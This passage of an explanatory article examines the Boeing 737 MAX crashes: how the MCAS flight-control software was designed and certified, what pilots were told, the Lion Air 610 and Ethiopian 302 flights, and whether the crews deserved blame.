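# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, MCAS and the blaming of the pilots

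## How MCAS was designed and what pilots were told, 2011 to 2018

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a single-aisle airliner introduced in the 1960s. Two crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at first put much of the blame on the crews. Later investigations gave more weight to the software, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to it, and how little Boeing had told them.

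A fair standard for judging those crews depends on what MCAS did and what they knew about it. Much of the public evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), known as the House report. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It criticizes Boeing severely, but it also reproduces many of the company's own emails and test records, which readers can assess separately from the report's conclusions.

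### New engines on an old airframe

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It chose instead to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737, the 737 Next Generation (NG). The 737 sits low because it dates from a time when passengers climbed stairs to board and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The NG's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 29 inches on Boeing's 757, so Boeing had to mount the bigger engines further forward and higher up.

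This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the airflow over the wing breaks up and the wing stalls, losing lift. When the MAX already had its nose high, the new engines tended to push it higher still. Test pilots noticed the effect in a wind-up turn, a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires for certification. The force on the control column is supposed to change smoothly, but on the MAX the pilots felt the resistance slacken as they pulled.

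Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. The company has always insisted that MCAS was a handling aid and not an anti-stall system, which is a fair account of its origins.

### What stabilizer trim does

An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts. The elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge, and the pilot moves them with the control column. The whole tail surface, called the horizontal stabilizer, also tilts. Tilting it, called trimming, sets how much nose-up or nose-down force the pilot has to hold. Pilots trim all the time as speed changes so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. On the 737, a thumb switch on the control wheel runs an electric motor that tilts the stabilizer. Two large wheels beside the pilots' knees turn as the stabilizer moves, and a pilot can crank them by hand if the motor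 has no power.

The stabilizer is much bigger than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough nose-down, a pilot can no longer hold the nose up by pulling back on the column. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected MCAS activations, the column became too heavy to move.

### MCAS step by step

MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the wing panels extended for takeoff and landing, were retracted. A crew flying by hand meets both conditions soon after takeoff, when it retracts the flaps. MCAS then activated if the angle of attack exceeded a set threshold. The MAX has two sensors for this angle, one small vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one on any given flight, switched to the other on the next, and never compared the two.

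Once triggered, MCAS ran the trim motor nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took a little over nine seconds, and by less at higher speeds. If the angle of attack really was high, the nose would drop, the angle would fall below the threshold, and MCAS would undo its own movement. But with a sensor stuck at a high reading, the measured angle stayed above the threshold and MCAS never undid the movement.

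The pilots had three controls that might help, and each affected MCAS differently. The thumb switch stopped MCAS at once and let the pilot trim back, but using it also re-armed the system, which started a new movement five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s a firm pull against a runaway stabilizer halted the motor, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS because a pilot in a wind-up turn is pulling back just when MCAS has to work. A pair of cutout switches on the console between the pilots cut electric power to the trim motor, which stopped MCAS for good and left the crew to trim by hand wheel. These switches were part of the runaway stabilizer checklist, an emergency procedure that 737 pilots already knew and that Boeing counted on as the defence against an MCAS failure.

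This example shows why it was dangerous to reverse only part of MCAS's trim. Suppose the aircraft starts in trim, the sensor reads high throughout, and MCAS moves the stabilizer its full 2.5 degrees each time. One crew trims all the way back after every activation, while another trims back only 1.5 degrees. The table gives the stabilizer's position in degrees nose-down from where it began.

| Activation | Full correction: after MCAS | Full correction: after crew | Partial correction: after MCAS | Partial correction: after crew |
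|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

If the crew takes back *r* degrees each time, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × (2.5 − *r*), until the stabilizer reaches its mechanical stop. In practice the steps would be uneven, because a crew that presses the trim switch early cuts the movement short. A crew that takes back all 2.5 degrees prevents the error from growing, but has to repeat the correction two or three times a minute for as long as it leaves the motor powered. If the crew takes back only 1.5 degrees, the error grows by a degree each round and the crew has to pull harder.

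Boeing had already built a more limited MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the column.

### The 2016 redesign

The MAX's first version of MCAS was also much milder. It was meant for high-speed manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience. It activated only when both the g-force (the acceleration that presses people into their seats) and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

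Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less on the tail at low speed, and the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall does not produce high g. That condition had prevented a broken angle-of-attack vane from triggering MCAS alone, though nobody seems to have thought of it as a safeguard. Without it, a broken vane could trigger MCAS at the low speeds of a climb after takeoff.

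The program's two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and chief project engineer Michael Teal, approved the change on March 30, 2016. Teal later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he signed off on MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### Why one sensor was enough on paper

Aircraft makers grade each possible failure by its consequences. The FAA's grades are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The grade determines how much protection the design needs. The design must not allow a single broken part to cause a catastrophic failure, but the rules for lower grades are looser.

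Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and as hazardous in a wind-up turn. Under its analysis, neither grade required a second sensor. The Indonesian investigators found that, because of the low grade, MCAS did not get a more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the design's problems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). They also noted that Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees of false movement or repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

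In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether some check took place. The sensors' vanes stick out of the fuselage, where birds and jetways hit them. CNN counted at least 216 US reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. That is a small number relative to the flights made in those years, but a sensor failure mattered more for MCAS because it had no backup except the crew.

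### Four seconds and ten seconds

The hazard grade therefore depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a false MCAS activation would look to them like an ordinary runaway stabilizer and that they would deal with it within four seconds. (The Los Angeles Times and AirlineRatings report three seconds; the difference may depend on whether the time taken to recognize the problem is counted.) MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

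Boeing's own evidence on this point was mixed. In an email of November 1, 2012, an engineer described simulator sessions in which test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome "catastrophic", because by then nobody could stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the grade to catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognize the problem quickly enough.

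Boeing did not raise it, but recorded the result in six versions of an internal MCAS document between July 2015 and June 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA about the result, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

One pilot's slow response in one session is weak evidence about pilots in general, and the session took place more than three years before the redesign, in a steep turn rather than a climb after takeoff. It is still hard to dismiss, because this was a professional test pilot in a session set up to study failures. The internal document also made the milder grade conditional on "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and on teamwork. A false angle-of-attack reading makes recognition harder than in a plain runaway, because the same bad data sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along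 with alerts about airspeed and altitude.

### The emails of June 2016

On June 13, 2016, a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS kept undoing his trim inputs, which is almost exactly what later happened in the crashes. Boeing's engineers discussed the problem less than three months after the redesign. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor looked at the flight data, remarked on the "ratchiness" of MCAS and recommended logging it as a problem for formal follow-up.

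On June 15 one engineer asked what would happen if an angle-of-attack or airspeed reading was faulty. A colleague answered, "MCAS shuts down immediately." This was wrong, because MCAS could not detect that a single plausible-looking reading was false. The next day another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply, on June 20, was that it probably was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The second crew in the table above is in that position.

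At a review meeting on June 22, the participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS triggered so that it would not interfere with trim in the manoeuvre the test pilot had flown. They also discussed a false high reading, and concluded that other systems would be reacting to the same fault, that MCAS was minor in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had judged that crews could manage the situation with well-understood piloting techniques. In a presentation to the FAA after the Lion Air crash, the company added that these experts had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. This is true if the crew trims back fully every time. The reasoning never appeared in the formal certification records.

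### The aim of avoiding simulator training

What pilots knew mattered if they were the safeguard, but Boeing had a commercial reason to keep their training short. The FAA sorts the training pilots need when they move between versions of an aircraft into five levels. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, Level B allows lectures or a computer course, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. From early on, Boeing aimed for NG pilots to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX.

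Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with that one customer. Simulators were also scarce, and even in January 2020 only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide. In July 2014, two years before the FAA provisionally decided the matter, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would need no simulator course. The FAA did settle on Level B in August 2016, and estimated that pilots could finish the approved computer course in about two hours.

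MCAS threatened this aim. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they presented it as a new function "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS internally but describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. Boeing objects that it named MCAS to the FAA many times and called it new, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence from regulators. A 2014 presentation to Southwest also included two slides on it.

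A few hours after the managers approved the stronger version of MCAS on March 30, 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which had been a fair description of MCAS before the redesign. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. His dealings with the FAA later became the subject of a criminal case. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables in its training report that list the differences between the NG and the MAX.

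Boeing's managers have defended these choices on safety grounds. Leverkuhn and Teal argued that a pilot who may fly an NG and a MAX on the same day is safer if both feel alike. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said that manuals should not contain more information than pilots can use. Both arguments have some merit, but neither explains why pilots should not know that the aircraft can trim itself nose-down based on readings from a single angle-of-attack vane. Without that knowledge, a pilot who saw the trim wheels turning could easily think Speed Trim was operating normally.

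Forkner kept opposing simulator training after the MAX was certified. In June 2017, when it seemed that Lion Air might want simulator sessions, he complained to a colleague that he was scrambling to undo it. The same month, he told a customer airline that there was "absolutely no reason" to require a simulator.

### Delegated certification

The FAA knew so little partly because of delegated certification, in which authorized Boeing employees do some of the approval work for the agency. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The practice long predates the MAX, and the FAA could not do all the work itself. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

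The FAA initially kept responsibility for approving the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw this in test flights. But the FAA group that decided on pilot training learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

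One of the authorized employees had agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and another, an engineer, had asked about the single sensor in 2015. At least four had prepared, reviewed or received the document that recorded the ten-second test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the test.

### An alert that did not work

The AOA Disagree alert could have pointed the crews towards the faulty sensor. It lights up when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment on the MAX, but in July 2015, while fixing another display fault, Boeing's software supplier made it depend on the AOA indicator, a separate dial that airlines had to buy as an option. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this side effect. The alert did not work on the more than 80 percent of aircraft that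 lacked the dial.

Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that safety was not affected, and the company put off the repair until 2020. In October 2017, one employee argued that pilots ought to know "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, about 200 MAX aircraft were flying without a working alert.

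Boeing and the FAA both hold that the alert was not critical to safety, and it called for no specific action by the crew. It could have helped pilots facing contradictory warnings, and the mechanics who looked at the aircraft afterwards, to diagnose the problem, but it would not have stopped MCAS or revealed that MCAS existed. Boeing has acknowledged that the alert would help a crew make sense of a failed sensor. The manual that Boeing issued to Lion Air in August 2018, a year after finding the fault, still described the alert as working. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the optional dial.

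## The two crashes and the case against the pilots, October 2018 to September 2019

The Lion Air aircraft had shown airspeed and altitude faults for several flights before it crashed. On October 28, 2018, a maintenance engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor to fix them. The replacement, a used part, read about 21 degrees too high. The flight computer defaults to the left sensor whenever the aircraft powers up, which probably explains why MCAS relied on the bad sensor that evening and the next morning. The AOA Disagree alert did not work on this aircraft, so the cockpit displayed no message about the sensor.

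### The flight of the evening before

That evening another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and "remained active throughout the flight", according to the preliminary accident report quoted in Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018). After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

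In the maintenance log, the pilots reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. They left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, and mechanics in Jakarta cleaned parts unrelated to the fault and cleared the aircraft to fly.

The first argument against the crew that crashed was based on this flight. Roger Cox, a retired investigator with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Fortune (2018) that he would want to know why one crew coped and the next could not. Tom Haueter, a former NTSB official, was harsher, saying on Good Morning America that the crew should have disabled the system and come back to land immediately.

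Neither comparison accounted for a third pilot. A captain from Batik Air, Lion Air's sister airline, was riding in the cockpit that evening and solved the problem, according to The Jakarta Post's *Cockpit voice recorder of doomed Lion Air jet depicts pilots' frantic search* (2019). The preliminary report did not mention him, and his presence became public only in March 2019. He did not have to fly, work the radio or read checklists, so he could watch what the aircraft was doing. The flight is good evidence that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could stop it with the cutout switches, but weaker evidence that two pilots would have done so without a third to help them.

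### Lion Air 610

The captain the next morning was Bhavye Suneja, aged 31, with about 6,000 flying hours. The first officer, Harvino, was 41 and had about 5,200. Suneja had the flu and Harvino was a substitute, according to Bloomberg's *On Malfunctioning Max, Captain Had the Flu and Copilot Was a Sub*. *Case Study Lion Air 610*, a commentary by the pilot James Albright, reproduces the investigators' second-by-second timeline, which shows what Suneja and Harvino each did.

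Suneja's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the runway at 6:20 a.m. Within a minute the crew also had warnings that the two airspeed readings disagreed and that the two altitude readings disagreed. Harvino asked whether Suneja wanted to return to the airport and got no answer. Suneja told him to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, and Harvino did not respond. Albright points out that the pilot who is flying is supposed to perform those steps, so Suneja either did not know them or was flustered.

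The flaps finished retracting at 6:22:33, and the stabilizer immediately ran nose-down for about ten seconds. Suneja called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose back up. Extending the flaps disables MCAS, which stayed off for more than two and a half minutes. Then the crew retracted the flaps again. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the decision, and neither pilot could have known that the flap lever controlled the software that had pushed the nose down.

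From 6:25:27 MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. Suneja countered it each time with the thumb switch. The switch moved the trim more slowly than MCAS did, so he had to hold it for about two minutes in all to counter a little over a minute and a half of nose-down movement. He kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet throughout.

Harvino spent much of this time on the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He had trouble finding it and at one point told Suneja that it did not exist. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a "flight control problem", gave the crew seven new headings in five minutes. An airline engineer was travelling as a passenger, and Suneja called him into the cockpit and asked him to look at what was happening.

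At 6:30:48 Suneja asked Harvino to take over. Suneja had countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, as Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) also reports, but the timeline includes no warning from him about how much trimming the aircraft needed. When Harvino took control, the stabilizer was at 5.4 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. MCAS activated five more times. The table lists the first four, and the fifth began about a second before the recording stopped.

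| Start of activation | MCAS trimmed down | Harvino trimmed up | Lowest stabilizer position | Harvino's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

Over those four activations, Harvino trimmed the nose up for 10 seconds, against 23 seconds of nose-down trim, and pulled harder and harder to make up the difference. Suneja was on the radio, asking for clear airspace above and below and giving the wrong flight number. When Harvino exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, Suneja replied, "it's ok". Ten seconds later the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. Neither pilot had touched the cutout switches when the recording stopped at 6:31:54.

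### The messages of November 2018

On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It described the stabilizer's repeated nose-down movements quite accurately but did not name MCAS. It directed crews to the existing runaway stabilizer checklist and listed nine possible symptoms.

The FAA's emergency directive of November 7 made the checklist compulsory for these symptoms, but did not name MCAS either. An earlier draft named it, but an FAA manager had the name deleted. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the agency, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in written answers that the FAA thought the name might confuse pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. He said the agency wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS."

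The directive could have named MCAS and explained it, because pilots read directives on the ground, days or weeks before they might need them, when they have time to learn how a system works. It was reasonable to focus on the action, since a crew losing altitude needs that more than an explanation, and the action was the same whatever had moved the stabilizer. But the manuals didn't name MCAS either, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out.

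Airlines kept asking Boeing for more information, and on November 10 Boeing sent them a second message that named MCAS and explained when it activated, how fast it moved the stabilizer and that it could activate repeatedly. Most MAX crews learned from this message that the system existed. Within three days, the Seattle Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about it.

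On November 27, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, in Fort Worth, and someone recorded the meeting. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software" that changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. He denied that a single failure could defeat it, because the function and a trained pilot together formed the system: "rightly or wrongly, that was the design criteria". He expected a software fix in perhaps six weeks. When Boeing's side argued that the procedure was the same whatever had moved the stabilizer, a union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

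The union official identified the weak point in Boeing's argument, because a pilot who is the backup for a component needs at least as much information about it as an engineer would want about any other backup. Boeing still saw little need for this two months later, on January 30, 2019, when it proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS through Level A training, which means reading a document. It wrote that the system did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA official who handled training replied on March 1 that the software change might not qualify for Level A, but agreed to evaluate the proposal.

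### The FAA's risk estimate

In early December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, if it kept flying with the emergency directive in force but without new software. The estimate covered the life of a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, and it assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly to a false MCAS activation. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

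The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this gambling with the public's safety. A rough calculation suggests why the FAA may have thought the odds acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years come to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. An average of 400 aircraft flying for the seven months to July would log about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was between 2 and 3 percent.

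That result depends almost entirely on the 99 percent figure. Two crews had met the fault by then, and one of them had crashed. Two flights are far too few to set a rate, but one crash in two would be unlikely if only 1 crew in 100 failed. If half of all crews failed and the rest of the estimate stayed the same, the FAA should have expected about one more crash before July.

Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later said in written answers that the agency did know after the accident that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to the committee's staff on other grounds, saying that pilots were "part of the system" and that the FAA counted on them to do their share. On February 14, 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described Lion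 Air 610 to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on the morning of March 10, 2019. Captain Yared Getachew, 29, had more than 8,000 flying hours, and first officer Ahmed Nur Mohammod had 361. Ethiopian Airlines had passed the November guidance on to its pilots.

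Soon after takeoff the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees, an impossible value for an aircraft climbing normally, and the captain's stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot for about half a minute and retracted the flaps. When the autopilot disengaged, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. Yared trimmed up briefly, and MCAS activated again. The crew reversed more of the second movement, and then Ahmed Nur suggested the cutout switches. Yared agreed, and they cut power to the stabilizer motor well under a minute after the first activation. The next MCAS command had no effect.

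But the stabilizer was still far from its position before MCAS started, so both pilots had to pull hard to keep the nose up. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum permitted speed. With the electric motor off, the pilots could move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel, which would not turn at that speed because of the force of the air on the tail. Pulling back on the column added to that load. Ahmed Nur tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

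Near the end of the flight, the crew restored electric power and trimmed the nose up with two short presses of the thumb switch, which barely moved the stabilizer. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

### The grounding

China grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had followed by March 12. The FAA let it keep flying, telling foreign regulators on March 11 that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. The following evening its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review showed "no systemic performance issues". On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths laid over each other, along with a part from the wreckage showing that the flaps had been up, as MCAS requires. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The order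 came at three that afternoon. When Ethiopian 302 crashed, 59 airlines were flying 387 of the aircraft.

### The case against the pilots

Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 4, 2019, suggested that the crew had carried out the procedure, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged the same day that false readings had activated MCAS on both flights. But on April 24 he told investors that Boeing had found no "technical slip or gap" in the design, and that actions taken or not taken had contributed to the outcome. On April 29 he said that the pilots had not "completely" followed Boeing's procedures. At a House hearing on May 15, Elwell said that the Ethiopian crew had never controlled their airspeed and had turned the electric trim back on. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican and a pilot, argued at the same hearing that pilots trained in the United States would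 have handled both emergencies.

William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, made the fullest case against the pilots in The New York Times Magazine in September 2019. He argued that a competent pilot should survive a bad design. He called the crashes a "textbook failure of airmanship" in which the crews, flying in daylight, failed to decipher a variant of a simple trim runaway, flew too fast at low altitude and did not throttle back. He did not defend MCAS, which he described, in a passage that Albright quotes, as an obscure function that Boeing had thought too innocuous to tell pilots about.

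Much of what these critics said about specific actions is true. The Lion Air crew never used the cutout switches, although the stabilizer kept moving against them for minutes. Albright adds that they could have survived simply by reducing thrust, leaving the flaps out and returning to land. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at takeoff thrust, which helped make the hand wheel useless. They also cut power to the electric trim before trimming all the way back, though the November guidance said they could use electric trim first. They later restored the power, against the checklist, and a few more seconds on the thumb switch after that might have saved them.

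Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specializes in how people work with machines, gave the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure the most direct answer to the charge about the cutout switches. In written replies after a hearing in December 2019, she said the signs of an MCAS failure were "significantly different" from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis. The checklist described a stabilizer that moves continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts, which the thumb switch interrupted. To Suneja, the trim would have seemed to respond every time he used the switch, while the stick shaker and the airspeed warnings suggested a different problem.

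Endsley also criticized the November directive because it did not explain MCAS or require training on it, and because its long list of symptoms did not single out this failure. Her argument fits Lion Air 610 better than Ethiopian 302, where Yared and Ahmed Nur quickly reached for the right switches. The decisive problem came afterwards, when the procedure left them with a trim wheel they could not turn.

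Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress in June 2019 that "the startle factor is real and it is huge", and that it interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse a crisis and act. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, who concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds after a startling event to regain their full mental abilities. This is a strong objection to Boeing's assumption that crews would respond within four seconds. Startle may also help explain why the Ethiopian crew neglected the thrust in the first minute, especially since a stall warning normally calls for more power. It cannot account for all of Lion Air 610, because Suneja flew the aircraft competently for minutes after the first shock, and workload and misleading symptoms explain that flight better.

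The Allied Pilots Association called it "inexcusable" to blame the pilots, CNN reported in May. Its president, Daniel Carey, told Congress in June that Boeing had made a "huge error of omission" by not disclosing MCAS, and that the last fatal mistake was the lack of thorough training for an MCAS failure. The complaint about disclosure applies fully to the Lion Air crew but less to the Ethiopian crew, who flew four months after Boeing had named the system. The Ethiopian crew had still received only written guidance, with no simulator practice for the failure.

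Claims about foreign pilots need separate treatment, because one crew's mistake is weak evidence about a country's pilots. Some of the evidence about individuals is serious. Albright counts 13 critical remarks in Harvino's training record, including one about misunderstanding stall recovery, and faults Lion Air for hiring and training cheaply. Ahmed Nur's 361 flight hours would not have qualified him for an airline cockpit in the United States, which generally requires 1,500.

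Other facts weaken the claim. Albright writes of pilots "plucked off the street with very little experience", yet both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on the 737, and Suneja had learned to fly in California. Graves's claim about US-trained pilots was untested, since no US airline crew seems to have faced a false MCAS activation in service. The closest evidence was the 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's test pilots reacted too slowly. Boeing had that result on file when Muilenburg spoke in April 2019, but the public did not learn of it until October.

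## What the investigators found, 2019 to 2023

The official investigations were still under way in 2019 while Boeing, members of Congress and commentators argued about the crews. Indonesia and Ethiopia each led the inquiry into the crash in its territory. The NTSB took part in both because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. It published its first conclusions in September 2019, the same month as Langewiesche's article.

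### The alarms missing from Boeing's tests

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared Boeing's safety analysis of the stabilizer trim with recorder data from the two crashes and from the Lion Air flight the evening before the first crash.

Boeing had tested a false MCAS activation by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the cause of the activation, so the pilots did not get the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off. The company told the NTSB that it had wanted to see how pilots reacted to the stabilizer movement, regardless of the cause.

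FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would immediately recognize and correct the movement, an assumption Boeing made on all its models. But none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, reacted as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing said that its simulator tests had covered MCAS's maximum movement and that pilots had reassessed the hazards after the 2016 redesign. This seems to conflict with the Indonesian finding that nobody had simulated the full 2.5 degrees, but both accounts could be true if the tests at maximum movement used the earlier limit of 0.6 degrees.

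The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The findings therefore don't establish whether the crews were at fault. They do weaken the argument that an MCAS failure was a simple trim runaway, because Boeing had tested only the simple version. The NTSB compared the crews' situation to that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a stream of failure messages that did not help its pilots identify the problem.

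The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments to account for every alert a failure would set off, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show a crew which action comes first. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

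### The international regulators' review

The FAA had also commissioned an outside review of how it certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union, Indonesia and Brazil. None of the team's FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The team interviewed FAA and Boeing staff and spent two weeks at Boeing reviewing certification documents. It could not see some material because of export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations. Its recommendations did not have to be unanimous.

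The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) helps explain how the FAA could follow its own process and still approve this design. When a manufacturer modified an existing aircraft, the rules required it to examine the change and whatever the change affected. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors but did not affect them, and they were the same as on the previous 737, so the rules did not require Boeing to examine them. The review team recommended that manufacturers also examine the parts that affect a change.

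Nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS, because Boeing did not identify it as a system that had to meet the FAA's rule on equipment that crews use. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached separate groups in fragments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal study, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

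The reviewers questioned a probability calculation too. Boeing had graded a false activation in a wind-up turn as hazardous, which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by the chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range at the time, which it put at one in a thousand:

P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴

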